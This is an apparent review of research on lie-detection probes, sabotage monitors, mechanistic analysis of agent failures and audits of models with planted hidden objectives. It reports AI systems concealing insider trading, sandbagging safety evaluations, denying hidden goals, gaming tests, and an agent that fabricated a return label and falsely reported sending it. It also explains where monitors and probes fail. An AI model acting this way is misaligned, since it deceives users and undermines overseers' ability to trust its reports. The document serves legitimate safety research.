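The detector flags a response when $S(y)$ exceeds a threshold. Researchers set the threshold by scoring responses to ordinary requests and choosing the value that only 1% of them exceed, which gives a false-positive rate of 1% on such requests. Averaging the token scores can hide a short lie. If ten tokens of a 200-token response score 5 and the rest score −1, the average is −0.7. Using the highest token score would catch this lie, but then a single stray token could cause a response to be flagged.

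Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. According to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), their tests included cases where the model concealed insider trading or deliberately underperformed on safety evaluations. They reported catching at least 96% of deceptive responses at a 1% false-positive rate.

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) could reproduce that performance only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. The code pooled the tokens of all the ordinary responses and set the threshold at the value that 1% of tokens exceeded, instead of first averaging the scores within each response. With the threshold set correctly, detection on a set of role-play scenarios fell from 96% to 73.2%. The scores hadn't changed, so the old threshold must have been too low, and the detector would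 have flagged more than 1% of ordinary responses.

A threshold that 1% of tokens in ordinary responses exceed can flag more than 1% of those responses if short responses tend to score high. Suppose 5 of 100 ordinary responses have ten tokens each and high scores, while the other 95 have 200 tokens each and low scores. The short ones contain only 0.3% of the tokens, so the threshold would flag all five, which is 5% of the responses.

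### Other kinds of lie

Later benchmarks report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest response. It is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for guessing, and it doesn't depend on a threshold.

Liars' Bench, which Kretschmar and colleagues published in 2025, collects lies that differ in their motive and subject. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, tested probes on four of its datasets, using a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. The table gives AUROCs for a logistic probe trained on separate examples, and for one trained on half of the dataset it was tested on:

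| What the model lies about | Separate training examples | Same dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Being a human or an AI, on instruction | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Knowing the user's gender, after training to keep it secret | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| The answer to a hazardous multiple-choice question | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Knowing how to do something hazardous | 0.13 | 0.95 |

The probes in the last column also had an easier task, because they read the activations after a follow-up question, "Was your last response deceptive?" Still, their scores suggest that the activations usually contain information about whether the response was deceptive, and that a probe trained on other lies learns the wrong direction for detecting it. An AUROC of 0.13 means the probe rated the honest response as more deceptive 87% of the time, possibly because the lies in that dataset are denials of dangerous knowledge, which resemble ordinary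 refusals. Reversing the probe would correct its scores on this dataset but make it fail on the first one.

More flexible detectors can have the same problem. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) trained whole models to say whether they had lied. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie in the training data but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on new kinds. Combining more datasets didn't help.

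Cooney and colleagues compared lies that models told on instruction with lies that models had been trained to tell. One of their models assumes that its user is female when it translates into French, but denies knowing the user's gender when asked. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest responses passed. For a probe built with Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' method, median balanced accuracy fell from 0.85 on instructed lies to 0.52 on trained ones (guessing gives 0.50). AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so the probe still ranked many trained lies above honest responses, but the threshold set on ordinary requests barely separated the two.

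The same probe also did no better than guessing on an ordinary model instructed to keep the user's gender secret, so training was not the only cause. But on the broader set of instructed lies, detection improved with capability across 31 models of 2 billion to a trillion parameters.

### Probes on agents

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) got much better results in *Telling FIBS* with more data and larger probes. They collected 163,016 transcripts of 28 kinds, and their best probes combine information from many tokens and several layers. They tested the probes on agents that had an ordinary task and, in some runs, an instruction to complete a hidden side task.

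After each action, the researchers added a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They supplied the answers "Yes" and "No" and compared the probe's scores for the two. This reduces an open-ended trajectory to one closed question, although the evidence still comes from the model's activations rather than its answer.

On SHADE-Arena, a set of sabotage scenarios, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best language model that read the agent's actions without its reasoning. The difference was larger at a 1% false-positive rate. On a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model, the best probe flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after sabotage began than a monitor based on Kimi K3, another large open model. The honest examples included earlier steps from the same runs, so a probe that merely detected the secret instruction would have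 raised false alarms on them. The researchers set each threshold using the test data, so these results don't show whether a threshold set on ordinary conversations would work.

They also tested eight models trained to deny a hidden goal, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues. Some denials had the same wording but were lies from one model and true from another, so no monitor reading only the denials could have told them apart. The probe's AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the eight models and 0.63 for the worst. But comparing the probabilities the model gave to admitting and denying the lie worked about as well, with a median AUROC of 0.913 against 0.908 for the probe. Keeping only lies that a monitor could recognise from the model's reasoning may also have made the test easier.

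*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that had not been told to lie. While doing everyday jobs such as returning purchases, the agents faced pressures such as a broken file or an order from an apparent authority. In one run, an agent couldn't open a return label, so it wrote its own text file under the original name, emailed it, and reported that it had sent the printable label. It scored higher on task completion than an agent that admitted the problem.

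Their linear probe for false claims had an AUROC of 0.979 on 332 runs by Gemini models. At a false-positive rate of 1% per turn, it caught 18.9% of the 37 deceptive runs, rising to 56.8% at 2% and 100% at 5%. A probe with a high AUROC can therefore still have a low detection rate at the strict thresholds needed for monitoring many turns.

Zhang and colleagues replayed Gemini's transcripts through a smaller open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and ran the probe on that model's activations rather than Gemini's. Whatever the probe detected must have been recoverable from the text, so the result is not evidence of how Gemini represents its own lies.

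### Deciding what counts as a lie

Researchers can label the paired statements because they know which system prompt they used for each. In free behaviour, someone has to judge whether the model believed something different from what it wrote and whether it meant to mislead. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that the lack of trustworthy labels is the main obstacle to progress. They focus on strategic deception, which means systematically trying to cause a false belief in order to achieve something.

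A misleading response may be only a learned habit. Smith and colleagues give the analogy of a dog that whines at the door as if it needs the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog may intend to fool its owner, or it may just have learned that whining opens the door. Telling these apart requires changing the situation, for example by making the owner sceptical, and seeing whether the behaviour changes.

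Role-play also makes it unclear whether a false statement is a lie. In one benchmark, a model plays an agent guarding secret documents and has to tell the President whether there has been a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro described its rigid posture and rush of adrenaline before assuring the President that everything was safe. The benchmark labels this response dishonest because it contradicts the system prompt, but the model may have been writing fiction. The insider-trading test has the same problem because the model plays a trading bot.

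A prompt can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, they found it very hard to make Gemini drop the claim. If the prompt had changed Gemini's belief about its identity, the claim wasn't a lie.

These doubts affect many labels. Hopkins and colleagues changed about 25% of their labels after a second model reviewed them. Cooney and colleagues had a model check Llama 3.3 70B's responses in the hazardous multiple-choice dataset from Liars' Bench. The checking model disagreed with the marked answer in 34% of the supposed lies and 13% of the honest responses. Random errors like these would pull AUROC towards 0.5, so they can't explain the 0.31 in the table, but they make any result on that dataset hard to interpret.

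Choosing a narrower target helps. Hollinsworth and colleagues look for knowing falsehoods, which are statements the model believes to be false, whatever its intention. In most of their training data, an earlier part of the same conversation establishes the truth, and they estimate that fewer than 1% of the labels are wrong. Their definition excludes true but misleading statements.

Zhang and colleagues avoid having to judge what an agent believes by using a language model to check the agent's report against the record of what it had seen and done. Their labels include concealment and evasive wording, but nearly all the deceptive runs in the probe test involved false claims, so the test provides little evidence about whether the probe detects omissions.

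No such record exists for lies about a model's own goals. Cooney and colleagues describe the problem as circular, because researchers can't show that a model is lying without first establishing what it believes, which is itself a form of lie detection. Any benchmark will therefore contain only lies that some method can already expose. Cooney and colleagues verified beliefs by reading the models' reasoning, which favours detectors that also read it.

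### When the direction changes during a conversation

Even with perfect labels, a fixed probe assumes that its direction keeps the same meaning. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, tested this assumption for factuality, mainly on Gemma 3 27B. They asked yes-or-no questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", supplied each answer in turn, and trained a linear probe on the activations at the answer. For a set of questions $Q$, they calculated the margin

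$$m = \sum_{q \in Q} \big[\phi(q, a^{+}) - \phi(q, a^{-})\big]$$

where $\phi$ is the probe's score, $a^{+}$ the factual answer and $a^{-}$ the other one. A negative margin means that the probe scores the false answers as more factual overall.

Telling the model it was "opposite day" and giving it a few examples was enough to make the margin negative. The probe might have learned which answer the model was expected to give, so the researchers retrained it with opposite-day prompts included. They then replayed two long conversations, one about whether the model was conscious and one in which it came to describe itself as a god. The margin stayed roughly the same for general science questions but became negative for questions about the conversation's topic. When the model played both sides of an argument about its own consciousness, the margin swung back and forth as the model switched roles.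 Clearly fictional stories had much less effect.

A lie detector with fixed weights and a fixed threshold could therefore be reliable at the start of a conversation but wrong later on the topic that matters. Checking it partway through with general-knowledge questions wouldn't reveal the problem.

The direction may no longer represent factuality on that topic, in which case the probe is broken. Or the model may now treat the false claim as true, in which case the probe is right and the model isn't lying, but the user still gets a false answer without a warning. Lampinen and colleagues prefer to describe the change as role-play rather than a change of belief. They tested only a few, rather dramatic conversations, and their probe was for factuality, so deception probes may not drift as much.

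Hollinsworth and colleagues found a related effect in a deception probe. They trained a model to steer enterprise customers towards a fictional company and to deny doing so, but to behave normally with free users. At a 2% false-positive rate, the probe flagged 94% of the model's denials to enterprise customers and 2% of its denials to free users. An auditor who used the probe while posing as a free user would have found almost nothing, although the model's weights were the same for both groups.

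### A monitor without a mechanism

A probe can still be useful without explaining deception. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak hope, that lie detectors will be one auditing tool among many, from a strong hope, that they will support confident claims about what a model believes. They consider the strong hope well out of reach. A probe can meet the weak hope by responding to something that accompanies lying, such as general misbehaviour, as long as it catches enough bad cases. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) found that success at detecting deception and success at controlling it do not always go together.

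A monitor needs a known error rate. Suppose 1 in 1,000 responses is deceptive, and a probe catches 73.2% of them at a 1% false-positive rate. Out of 100,000 responses, it would flag about 73 deceptive ones and 999 honest ones, so roughly one flag in 15 would be correct. Reviewing 1,072 responses instead of 100,000 could be worthwhile, especially since a probe takes far less compute to run than a second language model. At the 18.9% detection rate from the agent test, reviewers would read almost as many responses but find only about 19 deceptive ones.

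Anyone with labels can measure these rates, and measure them again when the model or its use changes. This is practical for an agent's false reports about its work, because a reviewer can check a sample of the reports against the agent's tool records. But a measured rate applies only to the kind of behaviour in the sample, and tool records can't show whether a model is telling the truth about its goals.

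## A web agent that acts on page elements that do not exist

Some agent errors are easy to label because nobody has to decide what the agent believes. If an agent tries to click a button that a web page doesn't have, a program can detect the mistake by comparing the action with a list of the page's elements. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) used this error to test how well the standard tools work on agents.

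Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, attempted tasks from Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark that uses live websites. At each step, the prompt contained the task, a simplified version of the page, up to three previous steps, and a JSON list of available actions. The model had to write a one-sentence thought and then copy an action from the list. Over 300 episodes, it produced 2,071 actions, 32.6% of which were not on the list.

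In one episode, the agent had to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on the website of CarMax, a car dealer. It tried to type into a box labelled "Search make, model, or keyword", but the list of page elements had no such box. It could have clicked the "Shop" link instead. Invented elements often had names like "Search", "Find" or "Explore", so the model seems to choose a plan that would work on many websites without checking whether it works on this one.

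The model can write any string as an action, so its behaviour is open-ended, but the label has only two values. "Valid" covers every action on the list, including useless ones. "Invented" covers actions on a search box that doesn't exist and on a real element whose identifier the model copied wrongly.

### Predicting and correcting the error

Aghzal and colleagues trained linear probes to predict this label. At the end of the prompt, before the model had written even its thought, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.80 on actions from new episodes. They conclude that the model has often committed to an invented action before it writes anything. The probe may instead recognise pages on which mistakes are likely, such as pages without a search box. A classifier trained on the words of the prompt would help to distinguish these explanations, but the study doesn't report one.

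They then used the probes for steering. Let $w$ be a probe's weights and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of each activation in the training data. The steering vector is

$$v = -\frac{w/\sigma}{\lVert w/\sigma \rVert}$$

and adding $\alpha v$ pushes the activations towards the "valid" side of the probe's boundary. These are some of the results:

| Where they steered | Strength $\alpha$ | Invented actions fixed | Valid actions broken |
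|---|---|---|---|
| End of the prompt | 40 | 41.5% | 10.8% |
| Start of the element's identifier | 20 | 75.6% | 3.1% |
| Start of the element's identifier | 40 | 85.4% | 7.0% |
| Start of the element's identifier | 80 | 0% | 96.9% |

At the best setting, steering would cut the errors in 1,000 actions from 326 to about 95, because it would fix 278 invented actions and break 47 valid ones. But the successful correction comes from a different position than the early warning. The probe had its AUROC of 0.80 at the end of the prompt, and steering there never fixed more than 41.5% of the errors.

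An action also counts as fixed if it is on the list, even if it is irrelevant to the task. The agent looking for a Tesla could click a link to job vacancies, for example, and the study doesn't report whether steering helped the agent finish its tasks. A program that rejected unlisted actions would catch every invented one without looking at activations. The direction is therefore more interesting as a clue to the cause of the error than as a way to fix it.

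The vector's effect depended partly on formatting. The researchers replaced the JSON list with a numbered one, told the model to answer in the new format, and applied the same vector. The share of errors fixed fell from 85.4% to 58.1%. These percentages are consistent with 35 of 41 errors and 18 of 31, which would give the 27-point drop a margin of error of about 20 points. Some loss is likely, but its size is uncertain. Lampinen and colleagues found that factuality directions can reverse during a long conversation, but here only the layout of the prompt and answer changed.

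### Looking for the parts responsible

To find the components behind the error, Aghzal and colleagues started with valid actions and tried to turn them into errors. They multiplied the output of one MLP at a time by ten, and separately added noise to individual attention heads. Changing most components made little difference. The errors that did result were often gibberish. In one case, a valid identifier became "VA R-1" followed by a string of zeros, whereas the original error was a reference to a plausible element, such as a search box, that wasn't on the page. Both count as invented under the two-valued label, so a researcher who looked only at the error rate could mistake general damage for the mechanism behind the original error.

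They also rescaled groups of components to try to correct natural errors. The best of several dozen combinations tripled the output of every head in layer 22 and halved the output of the MLPs in layers 22 to 24. It fixed 8.9% of invented actions and broke 2.4% of valid ones. When they also tripled the output of the heads in layer 27, the intervention fixed only 5.9% and broke 27.6%.

Aghzal and colleagues take this as evidence that the computation is spread over many components. They may be right, but rescaling is an imprecise test. Tripling a head's output strengthens all of it, including any part that favours the missing search box. In the verse experiments, patching in activations from a contrasting prompt worked much better than switching heads off. A small circuit for invented actions, if one exists, might respond to a more specific intervention too.

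Because the researchers had no contrasting prompt to supply activations for such an intervention, they added noise to one part of the prompt and then restored the original activations piece by piece. They did this for cases in which the invented identifier began with "Search". Noise on the action list lowered the probability of "Search" to 0.33, while noise on the task description left it at 0.67.

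Restoring the activations at layer 27 then raised the probability by 0.36, while restoring a single layer's attention or MLP output recovered at most 0.075. The layer 27 result is probably weak evidence of localisation, because that is the last of the model's 28 layers and the restored position is likely the one where the model predicts "Search". Restoring the activations there would bring the word back whatever had caused it. The earlier drop in probability is better evidence that the action list matters.

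Knowing that the list matters doesn't identify the cause. The Eiffel Tower prompt has a single landmark to replace, but an action list has many entries, and the agent might invent a search box because of one misleading entry, the absence of a useful one, or the length of the list.

The source of the answer also varied between examples. Adding noise to the list changed a valid choice only when the chosen identifier appeared nowhere else in the prompt. In about half of the valid steps, the agent had used the same identifier before and could copy it from its history. This second copy causes a problem similar to that of GPT-2's backup name movers, except that the backup is in the prompt rather than inside the network.

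### Why there is no matched pair

These experiments challenge what Aghzal and colleagues call localizability, the assumption that the same small set of components and input positions accounts for a behaviour across examples. They also challenge stationarity, the assumption that the runs being compared share a stable baseline. In the web data, valid and invented actions usually come from different pages, tasks and histories, so swapping activations between them would change all three at once.

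Aghzal and colleagues therefore tried to build pairs of runs. They took steps in which the agent had chosen a valid action, removed that action from the list, and ran the agent again. It invented an action in only 38% of cases and chose another valid one in the other 62%. The two runs also diverged quickly. One step later, the agent made the same choice in only 28% of pairs, and the word overlap between the two pages was 0.52, where 1 would mean identical vocabularies.

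The 38% could still serve as pairs for the first step, before the runs diverge. A researcher would have to deal with the shift in token positions after the removed entry, and the pairs would over-represent situations in which the agent was already close to inventing an element. The experiment shows that matched pairs are scarce and unrepresentative for a single step and stop matching over several steps, but it doesn't rule out patching within one step.

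Working backwards from a natural error is harder because whether an action is invented depends on how the output relates to the page. Adding a search box to CarMax's page would make the agent's action valid without changing a word of its output. In the landmark example, by contrast, the correct answer and the model's output change together.

An earlier position paper by Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, *Toward Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Agents*, adds a third assumption, that the model is a closed system. Researchers use patching to find causes inside the network, but a live website can change between two runs, so the same computation can succeed in one and fail in the other. Saving copies of the pages would solve this for a single step, but if a patched agent then clicked on something the original agent never opened, there might be no saved copy of the next page.

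The position paper also separates errors that are visible in one output, such as a missing bracket, from errors that develop over a trajectory. In one example, a user asks for Cristiano Ronaldo's World Cup statistics from ESPN, and the agent ends up on Wikipedia. Every click along the way may work, so a check against the action list would pass every step. The cause may lie several steps before the mistake becomes obvious. The paper illustrates such failures with invented page elements, which are easier to study because a program can identify each one from a single action.

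Aghzal and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only one model on one kind of task. They expect the same difficulties with other agents, and they cite earlier work in which even frontier models invented page elements. That work shows that stronger models make the same kind of mistake, but it doesn't show that the mistake has the same cause or is equally spread out inside them.

### An agent that can only ask or act

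A much smaller task gave clearer results. In *Human Interventions as Labels*, Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026) gave an agent a workspace with three items and a one-line request, such as shipping a draft addressed to Sam. The agent had to either act on one item or ask a question. The task used matched pairs, which the web agent lacked. Each request appeared with the same wording in two workspaces, one where it clearly referred to a single item and one where it was ambiguous.

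The researchers studied one failure, asking the user a question when the request was already clear. They could use only models that sometimes asked and sometimes acted on clear requests, which left five of thirteen model families. They trained a probe to predict whether a model would ask or act, using its activations at the last token of the prompt. The probe was almost perfect, but on Qwen2.5 3B a classifier using only the content of the prompt had an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.99, so the probe's accuracy proved little. They therefore tested the probe's direction by intervention.

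Let $d$ be the probe's direction, scaled to length one, and $a$ the activations. The intervention sets the position along $d$ to a target $c$ and leaves everything else alone:

$$a' = a + (c - a \cdot d)\,d$$

The milder version sets $c$ to the average position when the model acted. The stronger version goes past that average by the distance between the two groups. If the averages were 10 for asking and 4 for acting, the milder target would be 4 and the stronger one −2. The table shows how often this turned an unnecessary question into an action, on requests that the researchers had not used to choose the layer:

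| Model | Milder version | Stronger version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 20% | 97% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 12% | 83% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 20% | 72% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 16% | 95% |
| Phi-4 | 75% | 100% |

After the stronger intervention, 95% of the replies Qwen went on to write acted on the correct item, so the change went beyond the first token. Random directions at the same layer changed nothing, but Zavattari and colleagues tested them only with the milder version. The fair comparison for Qwen is therefore 20% with the milder version against 0% with random directions. The stronger version pushes the activations past where they typically are when the model acts, so it is stronger evidence that this direction can force the decision than that the model normally decides this way.

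Other directions can also make the model act instead of asking. One comes from the difference between telling the model always to ask and telling it never to ask. On Gemma, the milder intervention turned all 76 questions into actions when it used this direction, but only 9 when it used the probe's. A successful intervention therefore doesn't show which direction the model uses, as is also the case when steering vectors that point different ways work equally well.

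A second, more informative probe predicted whether a request was ambiguous. In four of the five models, it was usually right even when the model asked an unnecessary question. Altering this signal in two models hardly ever changed whether they asked. Those models apparently represented the request as clear but didn't use that information when deciding whether to ask. If so, making them better at recognising ambiguity would not solve the problem. In Phi-4, by contrast, unnecessary questions came with more uncertainty about the request.

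### Does the two-way choice explain the difference?

The 97% comes from moving a whole layer's activations along a direction learned from a two-valued label, while the 8.9% comes from rescaling heads and MLPs, so the gap between them doesn't show that the web agent is far more resistant to explanation. The web agent's counterpart to the 97% is the 85.4% from steering, which falls within the range of the five ask-or-act models. Neither study identifies the heads or MLPs that compute its direction. Zavattari and colleagues did not report changing the format of their prompts, so their directions might also lose some of their effect in a new layout.

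The two-way choice does make the result easier to measure and interpret. Every reply starts with one of two words at a known position, so one forward pass gives the logit difference. Once the agent stops asking, only three items remain, and the request identifies one of them. When steering stops a web agent from inventing a search box, the agent must still choose from the whole list, and the researchers have no record of which action would have been best.

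The number of options is thus a plausible part of the explanation, but the studies also differ in their models, prompt lengths and how realistic their tasks are. A better test would keep the web pages and ask the agent only whether the element it wants is on the list. If a direction reliably controlled that answer in several formats but still failed to control the choice of action, the size of the output space would be a more convincing explanation for the failure. Adding items and actions to the small workspace would test the same idea by enlarging the output space instead of shrinking it.

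Zavattari and colleagues also found a failure whose cause was outside the network. They had first planned to study agents that repeated a question after the user had answered it, which happened in 45% to 67% of episodes across three models. They then noticed that the second prompt left out the agent's own question. When they included it, the failure disappeared in both models they retested. Someone who had started with the activations might have found a direction that controlled repeated questions and concluded that the model was at fault.

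### Comparing a text classifier with agents

In *From Features to Actions*, Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026) at the Vector Institute in Toronto tried to compare closed and open tasks directly. For the closed task, they trained classifiers to decide whether a job advertisement was for an IT job, and ranked the words by their influence on the answer. They then altered the inputs slightly and measured how similar the new ranking was, using a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings. It was 0.86 for a simple model based on word frequencies and 0.61 for a small neural network, so the stability of the attributions varied considerably even on a two-label task.

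The agent data were records of 50 airline customer-service tasks and 33 web tasks. GPT-5 read each record and judged whether the agent had broken any of six rules, such as keeping track of the task's current state. On the airline tasks, it found state-tracking errors in 53% of failed runs and 19% of successful ones. The agent succeeded in 38% of runs with such an error and 74% of runs without one.

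Chaduvula and colleagues conclude that attribution can't reliably diagnose why an agent failed, but that judging the full record of a run can. But their attribution test didn't examine the agent's own model. They reduced each airline run to six yes-or-no labels from the judge, trained a new classifier to predict success from those labels, and calculated how much each label influenced that classifier. The labels don't record when anything happened, so no method could have used them to find the step where a run went wrong. They also didn't check the judge's diagnoses by correcting the supposed error and rerunning the agent.

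One table lists 28 successes in the 50 airline runs, but the percentages in another fit 31 successes and 19 failures. On the second set of counts, the state-tracking errors occurred in 10 of 19 failures and 6 of 31 successes. By Fisher's exact test, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time. Across six independent rules, at least one would show such a gap by chance about 15% of the time. State-tracking errors are a plausible cause of the failures, but the study doesn't establish causation.

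### Tracing an action through earlier turns

Researchers can apply attribution to an agent's own words if they trace those words back through the conversation. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) gives the example of an airline agent that tells a customer, "your travel insurance will provide a full refund". Ordinary attribution points to the most recent tool result, which only confirms that the booking has been cancelled. But the claim rests on the agent's earlier assessment, which combined the customer's health reason with an insurance record.

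Tokengeist scores the earlier turns for their influence on the claim, picks at most three, and repeats this for each one. When it reaches a tool result, it jumps to the turn in which the agent called the tool. It stops when it reaches a user message or the system prompt, or after eight steps. This produces a graph of which turns influenced which.

The researchers tested it on 685 conversations with reference graphs. Across four open models, a single round of attribution found between 11% and 38% of the original sources, while repeated rounds found between 82% and 94%. Finding the route was harder. On the longer customer-service conversations, the best configuration scored 63% on a measure that penalises both missing and false links.

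This is useful for checking where a claim came from, but it isn't a mechanistic claim about the model. Repeated rounds helped even when the scores were based on similarity of meaning, without access to a model's activations. On the customer-service conversations, they raised the share of sources this version found from 40% to 77%. Language models also produced the reference graphs, and people reviewed a sample. Tang and colleagues state that their scores measure agreement with these annotations, not with the model's internal causes.

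Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, ask how much each earlier step raised the probability of the action that the agent eventually took. They reveal the record one piece at a time, where a piece is a message, a thought or a tool result, and calculate the gain from piece $C_i$:

$$g_i = \log p(a \mid C_1, \ldots, C_i) - \log p(a \mid C_1, \ldots, C_{i-1})$$

where $a$ is the final action. They then remove sentences from the pieces with the largest gains to find the relevant wording. In one case, a customer asked about a delayed parcel and the agent issued a refund. The method traced this to a stored memory that earlier refunds had received high ratings. No error message would have revealed the problem, because the refund itself went through.

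Order affects these gains. If two pieces contain the same information, the first will tend to get the credit because the second adds little. The web agent's prompt puts its history before the current action list, so an identifier that appeared in both would probably be credited to the history, even if the agent could have copied it from either. Removing each source separately and then both together would detect this. Qian and colleagues demonstrated their method on eight cases they constructed, all with Llama 3.1 70B, so it is unclear how often it would find the right cause in ordinary use.

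### Probing for a goal

Tracing one action does not show what an agent is trying to achieve. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied this by asking GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, to move through a grid to a goal square. The model could see the whole grid and move up, down, left or right at each step. A standard search algorithm gave the best moves, so the researchers could tell exactly when the model made a mistake.

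Probes on the model's activations recovered a rough map, including the approximate positions of the agent and the goal, as well as moves several steps ahead. The activations held more of the map and the longer plan before the model wrote out its reasoning, and more about the next move afterwards. The agent's actions broadly matched what the probes recovered.

When a model writes open-ended reasoning before choosing from a fixed set of answers, the probabilities of those answers, which are the usual outcome measure, can become uninformative. This happened even with four possible moves. Once the model had written its reasoning, it gave the chosen move a probability close to 1, however uncertain it had been beforehand. Arghal and colleagues therefore ran the agent ten times on each grid and counted how often it chose each move.

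Finding the goal square's position in the activations with a probe also doesn't show that reaching the square drives the agent, because the prompt describes the grid and the model has to represent the square to read the prompt. In one test, the researchers placed a useless key in the grid. The agent picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves went towards it. When two routes were equally short and the key lay on one of them, the agent collected it in 67% of runs. A probe for the goal square alone would not reveal this attraction, and the researchers could measure it only because they had placed the key themselves.

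## Auditing a model for a hidden objective

The researchers who built the grid drew the goal square, so they knew what the agent was supposed to do. In an alignment audit, auditors have to work out what a model is trying to do without a list of candidate answers. Their finding is a sentence, such as "it does whatever it expects its graders to reward", and for an ordinary model nobody can look up whether it is true. Researchers therefore practise on models in which someone has planted an objective.

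### Four teams and a fake Oxford paper

Marks and colleagues ran the best-known exercise of this kind in 2025, using a variant of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5. The model's hidden objective concerned reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers during training. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), which reused the model, describes its training. The model first learned from synthetic documents about an invented Oxford paper, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. Some were harmless, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes, and others were dangerous, such as a dislike of advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal that it was.

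The other five preferences appeared only in the documents. If the model had learned only 47 separate habits, it would be unlikely to act on these five, so they can test whether it had learned the general objective.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams looked for a model's hidden objective without knowing what it was, and three found it. One of their techniques was to inspect the active features of a sparse autoencoder. Another was to have the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, since training it to keep a secret as an assistant may not affect what it writes as a user.

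It is hard to tell how much the autoencoder helped beyond what the auditors could learn by searching the training data and questioning the model. People can't repeat a blind audit once they know the answer, so Bricken and colleagues reran this one with AI agents. The agents succeeded with an autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, including the fake Oxford documents, and failed with one trained without those documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that an autoencoder trained on such documents may be little more than a complicated search engine for incriminating training data.

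The agents built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an autoencoder trained only on generic text. It didn't reliably help them, whether or not they could also search the training data. It had features for single habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not for the idea of reward-model bias. Searching the pretraining text worked much better, because agents that searched for "reward model" found the fake paper almost immediately. Agents that could also search the later training data did worse, because they mostly searched that instead. For this model, the agent experiments give little evidence that the autoencoder adds much to data search, but they can't show how much it helped the human teams.

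When researchers plant an objective in a model, they have a known answer to compare with the auditor's, as in a closed task, but someone still has to decide what counts as a match. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues required a report to establish that the model knew its habits were documented reward-model biases. They thought an earlier grading rule gave too little credit to evidence from activations, so they changed it and checked the new rule against 22 reports they had graded by hand.

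### Fifty-six models with secrets

Testing a tool on one model can't show whether it works in general, so Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or writing code that only passes the given tests. They taught each behaviour through either example conversations or documents describing it. They then trained the models not to confess, using either examples of good denials alone or a method called KTO, which also penalises confessions.

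The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. After 25,000 tokens it made ten guesses, and a run succeeded if any of them matched the planted behaviour. The success rates therefore measure how often the guesses included the right hypothesis, not how often the agent knew which guess was right, and in a real audit nobody would mark the guesses.

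| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a helper model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Supplying the start of the model's reply, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

Only the last of these tools uses activations. Without the helper model, the three best tools did no better than chat. Having models continue raw text worked especially well when they had learned their behaviour from documents, probably because they then write text similar to those documents.

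Whether the internal tools helped depended on how the model was trained. On document-trained models with the milder training against confession, the five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the KTO-trained models, they lowered it by about 4 points. In the hardest group, which combined example conversations with KTO, nine of the twelve tools did worse than chat alone. Someone who tested only the easiest group would have concluded that interpretability helps auditors.

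A tool can also produce good evidence that the agent fails to use. When a model's secret was writing code that only passed the given tests, the autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and never tested for the cheating. Honesty steering made models claim misalignment they didn't have, and the agents wasted time investigating it. The tools did help when the secret was scepticism about AI regulation. The agent found it in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with the autoencoder, and 14 with an activation oracle, a tool that answers questions about activations. But the agent found it in 15 runs when it could supply the start of the model's reply, with a helper model.

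The agent has to think of the right hypothesis before it can test it, whereas in the Mary and John example the evidence only has to favour one of two known answers. Sheshadri and colleagues found that thinking of the hypothesis was harder than testing it.

### Why planted secrets may be too easy

Adding a behaviour with a short extra stage of training can leave traces that ordinary training would not. Minder and colleagues found that comparing a model's activations before and after such training often reveals what the training was about. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the training method matters. They built 61 models of about a billion parameters with three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They adjusted the training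 so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often.

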